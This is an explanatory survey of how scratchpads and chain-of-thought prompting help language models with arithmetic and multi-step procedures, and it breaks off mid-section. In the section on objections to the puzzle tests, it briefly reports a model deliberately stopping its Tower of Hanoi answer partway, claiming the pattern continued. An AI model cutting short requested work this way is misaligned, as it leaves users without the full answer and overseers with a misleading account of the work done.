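# Scratchpads and chain of thought as a fix for algorithmic failures in language models

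## How scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting work, and what the first experiments found

Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting both get a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the scratchpad, a space before the answer where the model writes the steps of a calculation, usually in a format it learned in training. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) got a similar effect without additional training, by showing the model a few worked examples in ordinary language.

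Both groups were responding to the same weakness in the language models of the time, which wrote fluent text and often correct computer code but failed at procedures a child can follow. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits. Such tasks require following an algorithm, a fixed list of rules, without a mistake at any step. They have only one correct answer, unlike tasks such as summarizing a news article.

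### Why a single pass runs out of room

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, such as word fragments or groups of one to three digits. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers once, which is called a forward pass. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which lets every position in the text draw information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information gathered at each position. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and starts the next pass.

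A language model has a fixed number of layers, so a pass has the same depth whether the question is 2 + 2 or the product of two thirty-digit numbers. Wide layers can do many operations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many operations a pass can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before.

A model that adds 5,347 and 4,653 without writing out any steps writes the leftmost digit of the answer first. That digit is 1 only because a carry starts in the units column and runs through all four columns, giving 10,000. The model therefore has to compute every carry in a single pass, before it has written anything. A pupil instead starts at the right and writes down each carry along the way.

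Writing out intermediate steps gives a language model extra computing time and memory. The model makes another pass through all its layers for each token it adds, and later passes can use the tokens that earlier ones produced. A written sequence of these steps is called a trace.

### The scratchpad for a sum

Nye and colleagues took models already trained on web pages and dialogue and trained them further (fine-tuned them) on problems with the full working placed between question and answer. At test time the model received only the problem and had to write the working itself. The working for 29 + 57 has four lines. Spaces separate the digits so that each is its own token, and C stands for the carry.

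| Line in the scratchpad | What happens |
|---|---|
| `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0` | The model copies the problem. It has added nothing yet, so the carry is 0. |
| `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1` | 9 + 7 = 16. The 6 goes after the comma, the 1 becomes the carry, and the 9 and 7 drop out. |
| `, 8 6 C: 0` | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. The 8 goes to the left of the 6, and the carry returns to 0. |
| `0 8 6` | No digits remain, so the last carry goes in front. |

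The model then closes the scratchpad and writes the answer, 8 6, without the leading zero. Each line contains the digits still to add, the result so far and the carry, which is all the model needs to write the next line. Apart from copying, the hardest thing the model has to do is add two digits and a carry.

Nye and colleagues gave several reasons for expecting scratchpads to help. A model with a scratchpad can spend more computation on harder problems. It can also write intermediate results into the text and attend to them later, so it doesn't have to hold them all in its internal activations. People can read the working, spot common errors and revise the scratchpad's format.

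The remaining reason is that writing out a token can remove small errors. Inside the network every quantity is a list of real numbers, which can be slightly off. If a system passes its state from step to step in that form, as the Neural Turing Machine of 2014 did, small deviations can accumulate. A written token has no in-between values, so when the internal state is slightly off from "6" but still closer to it than to any other digit, the model writes 6 and the next pass starts from an exact 6. If the deviation is large enough to tip the choice to 5, however, the trace contains an exact 5 and the later lines build on that error. Nye and colleagues offered this argument as a design aim and ran no experiment that isolates the effect.

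### Results on sums, polynomials and programs

For addition, Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. Some models learned from sums with the working written out, others from sums and answers alone. They tested the models on 10,000 new sums of up to eight digits, plus 1,000 with nine digits and 1,000 with ten. Above a certain size, the scratchpad models solved the shorter sums, while even the largest model without a scratchpad failed at them. On nine and ten digits, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while the scratchpad models did better the larger they were. Nye and colleagues plotted these results without giving exact numbers. Success on problems longer than those in training is called length generalization, and two extra digits is a modest test of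 it.

Nye and colleagues tested whether scratchpad models did better simply because they saw more information in training, where every example spelled out the carries. They took models trained with scratchpads and trained them further to answer directly. The earlier scratchpad training brought no significant benefit, which suggests that writing out the steps while answering is what helps.

In the polynomial task, the model had to evaluate an expression such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. In the scratchpad, it wrote out the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) and then the total. Using the scratchpad raised the accuracy of a 137-billion-parameter model with four examples in its prompt from 8.8% to 20.1%. It raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model from 31.8% to 50.7%, which still left about half the problems wrong.

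Predicting the output of a Python program is a more general task, because the algorithm changes with every problem. The scratchpad lists each line of code as it is executed, followed by the current values of the variables. On short artificial programs, the scratchpad raised the accuracy of fine-tuned models from 20% to 41.5%. On programs written by people, the scratchpad model did worse at first. After training on only 374 tasks, it solved 5.1% of the test tasks, compared with 10.3% for the model that predicted the output directly. A task counted as solved only if the model was right on all three test inputs. The scratchpad model was right on slightly more of the individual inputs, 24.6% compared with 22.0%.

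More data reversed the result. Nye and colleagues had the model write some 17,000 more programs, ran them to obtain true traces, and trained on those. The scratchpad model rose to 17.3%, while direct prediction fell to 5.1%. Adding millions of single-line examples and about 670,000 traces of programs from coding contests raised the scratchpad model to 26.6%. Only the scratchpad models were trained on this last batch of data, so the fair comparison is 17.3% against 5.1%.

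In all the experiments, the scratchpad had to fit into 512 tokens. Only 212 of the 500 Python test tasks had traces short enough, and the scores cover only those. Nye and colleagues wrote that future work would need longer context windows and a way for models to learn to use scratchpads without hand-written working. For the second, they proposed reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Correct answers would earn a reward that shrank as the scratchpad grew longer.

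### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt, not the models' weights. For most of their arithmetic tests, they put eight worked examples before the question, each with a problem, a few sentences of reasoning and the answer. The comparison prompts used the same examples without the reasoning. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, adding the reasoning raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%.

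The gain depended on model size. The score of Google's LaMDA with 8 billion parameters fell from 3.2% to 1.6% when it reasoned before answering, and Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. The experiments' controls have remained useful longer than these scores, which describe the models of 2022.

To test whether the extra tokens in a chain of thought helped merely by giving the model more computation, Wei and colleagues had it write dots in place of the reasoning, as many as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. To test whether the reasoning only helped the model recall relevant knowledge, they moved it after the answer, so that the answer could not depend on it. On GSM8K, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 6.5% with ordinary prompting, 6.4% with dots, 6.1% with the reasoning after the answer and 14.3% with the reasoning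 before it, so both the content of the steps and their position mattered.

Two artificial tasks tested inputs longer than the examples in the prompt. In one, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". The examples had two words each. With chain of thought, PaLM was nearly perfect on two words, then scored 94.8% on three and 63.0% on four. Ordinary prompting failed on these longer names. The drop of more than thirty points from three words to four is large, given that the rule stays the same. The other task asked whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or had not flipped it. Chain of thought also worked on longer inputs here, and larger models did better, but accuracy was lower than on inputs as long as the examples.

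Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers to GSM8K problems. In 8%, the only fault was the arithmetic. For example, given three bushes with 25 roses each and eight thorns per rose, the model correctly set up 3 × 25 × 8 but wrote 300. Another 16% had a wrong number in an otherwise sound argument, and 22% lacked one step. The remaining 54% needed substantial rewriting, mostly because the model had misread the problem. Few of the errors were purely arithmetic, so using a calculator for the equations did little for PaLM, whose score rose from 56.9% to 58.6%. Nearly all of a sample of 50 correct answers had sound reasoning, but Wei and colleagues wrote that there is "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths". Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, make the same point about newer systems, noting that writing the steps down does not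 ensure that one validly follows from another.

In the addition scratchpad, a known algorithm determines every line, the model has seen thousands of instances, and anyone can check each line against the rule. In a chain of thought about a word problem, the model has to work out the steps and then carry them out, with eight examples to show the style. The wording of the examples can matter a good deal. In a preliminary trial on reversing a list of five items, two of Wei's co-authors could not write examples that worked, while a third wrote some that led the model to solve the task perfectly. The two techniques overlap, since Nye and colleagues also prompted with a few examples and the letter task has a fixed procedure. Still, a model's failure at long multiplication after a prose prompt is weak evidence about what a model trained on column-by-column working could do.

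### What the theorems establish

Several groups have since worked out mathematically how much written steps add. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied which problems a transformer can solve as the number of intermediate tokens grows with the input length. Earlier work, some of it their own, had shown that transformers that answer without intermediate tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰. This is the class of problems solvable by circuits with a constant number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, including gates that output the majority value of their inputs. Such circuits work in parallel and cannot carry out a long chain of dependent steps.

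Merrill and Sabharwal proved that intermediate steps add little to what a transformer can compute if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, n. If the number of steps grows in proportion to n, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

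The construction for automata resembles the scratchpad for sums. The transformer reads the input and writes the automaton's starting state as a token. In each later pass, attention looks up the next input symbol, the feed-forward part applies the rule for that symbol and the current state, and the model writes the new state. The proof requires an idealized form of attention and a slight change to the usual layer design. The claim that no transformer can do this without intermediate steps depends on the widely held conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of n.

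Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, instead assumed numbers with a fixed count of bits, which is closer to real hardware. They proved that T written steps let a transformer of constant depth compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. Each token records the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs, and the feed-forward part combines them. This works because each token is written back into the input, so a result that took several layers to compute is available at the first layer, and the model can use its full depth to compute the next gate.

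This also explains why the dots in Wei and colleagues' experiment did not help. The network writes the same dot whatever it has just computed, so the dot carries no result back to the bottom layer. Extra positions do give a network more room for parallel work, and newer models have shown some benefit. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from 21.1% to 24.1% on a task of adding two recalled facts, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that such filler helped another model on some artificial tasks, but did nothing on its arithmetic task and did not match written steps.

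Li and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers. In one task, the networks had to work out the combined effect of a long series of rearrangements of five objects. When the networks wrote no intermediate steps, accuracy stayed mostly around 20%, which is what guessing among five options would give. When they wrote out the steps, even shallow networks solved the task. Another group of networks was trained to predict the same intermediate results but could not read them back as input, and did far worse. This agrees with what Nye and colleagues found when they removed the scratchpad after training.

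The theorems do not show that models fail at long multiplication because it is impossible in a single pass. Multiplication of whole numbers is in TC⁰, so the general bound does not rule out a transformer that multiplies in one pass. The stricter bound of Li and colleagues, for transformers that compute with a fixed number of bits per number, does rule it out, but only for sufficiently long factors, and it does not give that length for any actual model. The more pressing obstacle is learning to do a task like this.

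### From possible weights to learned ones

A theorem of this kind describes a set of weights, built by hand, that makes a transformer carry out the algorithm. Training instead starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve predictions on a finite set of examples. Nothing guarantees that training will arrive at the weights in the proof. It may arrive at others that fit the training examples by some shortcut and fail on longer ones. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their positive results do not directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively.

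Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, closed part of this gap for a very small case. They proved that ordinary gradient-based training can teach a one-layer transformer to track a state through a series of changes step by step. How well the solution works on problems longer than those in training depends on the task. If exactly one change leads from any given state to any other, as when a dial turns, the network can solve much longer problems. If many different changes lead from one state to another, as with rearrangements of objects, the network's attention spreads to irrelevant parts of the text, and it can only solve problems up to a constant multiple of the training length. Training the network on its own longer traces, doubling the length each round, extended this range.

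Written steps can also make a problem easier to learn, even when a model could in principle solve it in a single pass. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) lists proofs that transformers trained with intermediate steps learn parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, illustrate a related advantage with 7 × 26. A model that has seen only single-digit products, multiplications by ten and additions can compute 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, then 140 + 42 = 182. All four steps are familiar from its training, although the original question is not. They also identify a drawback, which is that a wrong intermediate answer changes the questions that come after it.

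### Reasoning models

Since 2024, developers have routinely trained reasoning models, which learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to write long traces before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Huang and colleagues note that such traces come from reinforcement learning, from fine-tuning on long chains, or from both. Nye and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2021, except that they wanted the reward to fall with every token generated. As with a scratchpad, a reasoning model learns in training to write out its working. As in chain-of-thought prompting, it writes mostly ordinary language and follows no prescribed algorithm, so it has to choose its own layout when multiplying two twenty-digit numbers, for example.

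## Long addition and multiplication with and without written steps

Long multiplication takes far more steps than long addition. Adding two numbers means adding one pair of digits in each column, plus a carry of 0 or 1. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two four-digit numbers give 16 small products and two twenty-digit numbers give 400.

### Why the middle digits are hardest

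The product 983 × 43 is small enough to work through in full. The total for each column is the sum of the digit products for that place value plus the carry from the column to its right.

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tens | 8 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 36 | 0 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 9 × 3 + 8 × 4 = 59 | 3 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
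| Thousands | 9 × 4 = 36 | 6 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Ten thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 42,269. In general, if the digits of the two factors are numbered from the right as a₀, a₁, a₂, … and b₀, b₁, b₂, …, the total in column k is the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1. The last digit of the total goes into the answer and the rest becomes the next carry. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* that the digit in column k therefore depends on every product with i + j ≤ k. For two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of the 16 products.

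Carries are also larger in multiplication than in addition. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, give the example of 99 × 99, where the tens column adds up to 81 + 81 + 8 = 170 and sends a carry of 17 to the next column. They tested five small models, with no written steps, on 16,991 products of numbers with up to four digits. Accuracy generally fell as more columns produced a carry. Wrong answers from the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 were off by only 1.1% on average.

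A model can find the first and last digits of a product with shortcuts that don't work for the digits in between. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the factors. Rounding the factors is often enough to get the first digit. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) suggests that Meta's Llama 2 models may in effect turn 592 × 392 into 600 × 400.

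Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, propose measuring the difficulty of a multiplication as the total number of digits in both factors times the number of nonzero digits. This gives 25 for 983 × 43 and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. In their tests of models from four developers, accuracy was often near zero when this measure exceeded 100. Presenting the numbers as images or speech lowered accuracy, although the models read the digits correctly more than 99% of the time.

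### How large a written step can be

A trace can still leave the model with a step that is too large. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained a network with about 10.6 million parameters, excluding its vocabulary tables, to split both factors by place value, multiply the parts and add the results. For 983 × 43, the model wrote all six partial products correctly (36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9). The format then required it to add all six in one step, and it wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

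To write the first digits of that sum, the model needed the carries from all six numbers, and it had no space to work them out. At the same stage of training, it solved 93.4% of additions of two numbers with up to three digits, but only 11.2% of 1,000 multiplications. Kasliwal suggests adding the partial products in pairs:

- 36,000 + 2,700 = 38,700
- 38,700 + 3,200 = 41,900
- 41,900 + 240 = 42,140
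- 42,140 + 120 = 42,260
- 42,260 + 9 = 42,269

Each line is then a sum of two numbers. Kasliwal has not tested this format, and the diagnosis comes from reading the model's traces. The test also sampled each token from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, which adds some errors.

Kasliwal's experiments with division are better evidence that step size matters. In the first format, the model had to guess large parts of the quotient, and it solved 4% of 25 test problems. With school long division, which finds one digit of the quotient at a time, it solved 56%. Kasliwal also changed the order of the training material, so the new format may not explain the whole gain. In a larger test, the model solved 86.7% of divisions by a one-digit number but only 9.4% of divisions by a two-digit number. With a two-digit divisor, each step again requires a hard guess, such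 as how many times 43 goes into 170.

A trace helps only if the model can carry out each written step reliably, and even much larger models can get small steps wrong. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B multiplying 62 by 79 in the school layout. It wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898, although no column in that sum produces a carry. After additional reinforcement learning, the model solved the same problem correctly.

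Very small steps also make the trace longer. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on single operations, such as multiplying two digits or picking out the third digit of a number. It got between 97.6% and 100% of these right. They then trained it to write out whole multiplications of a four- to six-digit number by a one-digit number, which take several such operations per digit. It solved 42.1% of them, compared with 13.5% for a model without the single-operation training.

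Training on a fixed layout can matter more than model size. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) compared GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model trained on written multiplications, with the far larger GPT-4, which was given five worked examples in its prompt. Both models wrote out their steps. GPT-2 Small scored 100% at all four problem sizes, while GPT-4 fell from 77% at the smallest size to 0% at the largest.

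### Multiplying without written steps

Models can now do some of this work in their internal activations. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* tested 13 models on multiplication problems that they had to answer immediately, with reasoning switched off and ten solved problems in the prompt. Most models multiplied three-digit numbers correctly more than 90% of the time but could not multiply five-digit numbers. The paper reports this in one sentence, without scores for each model.

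Accuracy on 1,000 products of four-digit numbers ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 71.8% and Gemini 3 Flash at 96.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 98.5%, but this may be too high because the test discarded any answer in which a model had reasoned first, and models tend to do that on harder problems. Qwen3.5-397B scored only 90.6% when the researchers ran it on their own machines, so small differences between models are hard to interpret.

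Bai and colleagues found that four-digit factors were also the smallest case in which ordinary training failed and a different kind of training succeeded. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products, showing it only questions and answers. It got less than 1% of whole products right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. The network quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later learned the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between. A twelve-layer network did no better.

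This failure is not a general limit on transformers. Bai and colleagues cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, and several of the large models above answer most such questions without written steps.

The training that succeeded, called implicit chain of thought, starts with written steps and gradually removes them. At first, each example had the full working between the question and the answer. For 8,331 × 5,015, the working included the partial products 41,655 and 83,310 and their running sum, 124,965, with all digits written from right to left. After every pass through the training data, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of the working. The network still had to write the later steps correctly, so it had to compute the missing ones internally. By the end, only the question and the answer remained.

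The same two-layer design then solved all 1,000 test problems. Its training examples covered only about one in a thousand of the possible pairs of four-digit numbers, so it can't simply have memorized the answers. Bai and colleagues looked inside the network and found that the first layer combines pairs of digits and stores information about their products in its activations at earlier positions in the text. These activations in effect replace part of the written scratchpad. When the network writes a digit of the answer, the second layer retrieves the products needed for that digit.

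In another experiment, Bai and colleagues used no written steps at any stage. They trained the network to predict the running total of each column as well as the digit. For 983 × 43, those totals are 9, 36, 62, 42 and 4. A linear function computed each total from the output of two attention heads, and training penalized errors in the result. With this added objective, the two-layer network reached 99%.

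For factors of this size, the steps do not have to appear in the output. The network had enough layers for the calculation, but ordinary training did not produce the right weights. Both successful methods gave it information about intermediate results during training. Nye and colleagues had found no significant benefit when they trained scratchpad models to answer addition problems directly. Removing the steps gradually may explain the difference, but the tasks and networks also differed.

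A network can do only a limited number of steps internally, because its number of layers is fixed. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used an earlier method, in which a model learns from the internal states of another model that writes its steps out. Without writing any steps, GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, reached 97% accuracy when multiplying four-digit numbers but only 10% with five-digit numbers. GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers and more parameters, reached 96% with five-digit numbers, up from 2% with ordinary training. It also answered about five times as fast as when it wrote the steps out.

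*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line. If the digit products form a two-dimensional grid, long multiplication needs only local operations, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This is a fair point about multiplication, but the designers of such a model choose the layout and operations to suit the algorithm, whereas a language model has to learn the procedure from a line of text.

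### Longer numbers than in training

*Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Dziri, Lu and colleagues, is more skeptical about what transformers learn from such problems. It represents a calculation as a graph of intermediate results connected by operations. In Kasliwal's summary, a transformer matches parts of this graph to parts that appeared in its training data instead of carrying out the algorithm, and it fails badly when the whole graph becomes too complex. If so, a model could score very well on problems of familiar sizes without having learned a procedure that works for any length.

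Kasliwal's addition results fit this prediction. With longer training, the small model solved 99.2% of sums of numbers with up to three digits, writing out its steps each time. It solved none of 486 sums of four-digit numbers, a length that wasn't in its training data. Bai and colleagues' network is harder to describe as matching familiar fragments, since it represents the digit products and combines them for new pairs of numbers. But they trained and tested it only on four-digit factors, so their experiment doesn't show whether it could handle longer ones.

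Tokenization may also explain Kasliwal's result. The model used GPT-2's vocabulary, in which many two- and three-digit numbers are single tokens, while four-digit numbers break into irregular pieces. The longer sums may therefore have differed from the training examples in a way unrelated to carrying.

### Carry errors, shifted digits and tokenization

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested addition on much longer numbers. They asked seven systems to add 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every system except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run programs. Most of the others already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

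Two kinds of error account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as though one had shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched those of such a shifted sum.

In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry a 1 from a column that adds up to 10. For example, it might give an answer to 11 + 19 that begins with 2 instead of 3. These errors usually leave most of the digits correct, while a misalignment can make nearly all of them wrong.

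| Model | Share of wrong answers with either error | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Close carries made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers.

The way a model splits numbers into tokens seems to affect the misalignments. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, whereas people group them from the right, as in 1,234,567. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which left no shorter group at the end. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which read one digit per token, usually shifted it by one.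 Bie and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Singh and Strouse, in which using separators to group digits from the right improved GPT-4's accuracy.

Models that use single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so these tokens are not a complete remedy. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce these errors, but that mixing token lengths undoes some of the benefit.

The experiment's prompt ended with "Write just the answer", but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason in a hidden trace before they reply, and Bie and colleagues do not report the reasoning settings. Their results therefore show what mistakes the models made under that prompt, but not how well the models add with or without written steps.

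### Tests with reasoning models

*Emotion Prompts Don't Help. Reasoning Does*, an informal comparison of prompts by sanand0, found that asking models to reason raised multiplication accuracy by 17 to 20% on numbers with four to seven digits. It did not help on numbers with eight to ten digits, where accuracy was about zero with every prompt. The test used only ten cases per prompt and model, and included models from 2025 such as a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

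Reinforcement learning can improve considerably on such results. In a thesis, Tattersall used it to raise a model's accuracy from 0% to 92% on products of two four-digit numbers and from 0% to 69% on products of two five-digit numbers. Accuracy also rose from 1% to 80% on products of a six-digit and a three-digit number, a combination outside the training range. This is better length generalization than Kasliwal's small model achieved in addition, though the numbers are still fairly short.

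sanand0 (2025), in *LLM Mental Math*, asked many models to work out seven fixed products, five times each. The largest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In an update from June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30. No model had solved the largest product in May 2025, but the expected answer in that earlier test contained a rounding error.

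The perfect scores come from only seven questions. The largest product uses the digits in order, so the models may have seen the answer in training. Readers cannot tell from the published summary whether the models could reason at length or use a calculator. The scores also do not cover models released since.

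## Why accuracy falls as the trace gets longer

A longer trace gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each step is right with probability p, whatever happened before it, and no later step can repair an error. The chance that all n steps are right is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99, this chance is about 50% for 69 steps and 8% for 255.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and, at the time, Meta, popularized this argument in March 2023 with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models write one token at a time). LeCun (2024) argues in *Objective-Driven AI* that if each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He accepts that training can reduce e, but considers the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

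Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the algebra is correct and that the open question is whether real systems meet its two premises. The first is independence: an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. The second is that a model never recovers from an error. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

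### The Tower of Hanoi

Much of the evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then puts the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for twenty disks.

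If both premises hold, the chance of a flawless solution depends heavily on the accuracy of each move:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

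On small puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or outperformed the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks, but its accuracy collapsed at around eight or nine. The reasoning traces grew longer with puzzle size until shortly before the collapse and then became shorter, although the models were mostly well below their token limit. The shortening was most pronounced in o3-mini.

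Shojaee and colleagues then put the recursive algorithm for the puzzle into the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The algorithm should have helped if the models had been failing to find the method, so the result suggests that they failed to carry it out.

Claude's accuracy also seems to fall faster than it would with a constant error rate. Even if "near-perfect" means solving 95% of five-disk puzzles, Claude would be getting 99.8% of moves right, and at that rate it would still solve about 43% of nine-disk puzzles.

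### Objections to the puzzle tests

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the experiments measured the limits of the test. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Models also sometimes stop on purpose. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

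Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable figure, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens. The test shows that the models can state the algorithm, which is common in textbooks and published code, but not that they can carry out the 32,767 moves themselves.

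The most damaging objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents share a boat and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted every attempt at these cases as a failure.

A later version of the paper drops these cases and limits the Tower of Hanoi to 12 disks, but the main results still hold. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten disks, it came within roughly the first 100 of 1,023. A model that ran out of space or stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list of moves. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggests that models cut their answers short. This could explain some of the shortening of the traces, but it doesn't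 explain the early wrong moves.

The later version also tests whether random sampling of tokens causes the collapse. When DeepSeek-R1 always took the most likely token, it failed at eight disks. With random sampling, it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. Random sampling is therefore not the main cause, but accumulated errors still could be, because a slightly inaccurate computation can make the wrong token the most likely one. R1's results fit a constant error rate per move quite well, since a rate that gives 18.2% success over the 255 moves for eight disks gives about 3% over the 511 moves for nine.

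Another objection was that supplying the algorithm made no difference because the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues answered by repeating the test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap sides, and again found no improvement. But their pseudocode for that puzzle tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search. This makes the result weaker evidence about how well models execute a known procedure.

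### Carrying out a plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

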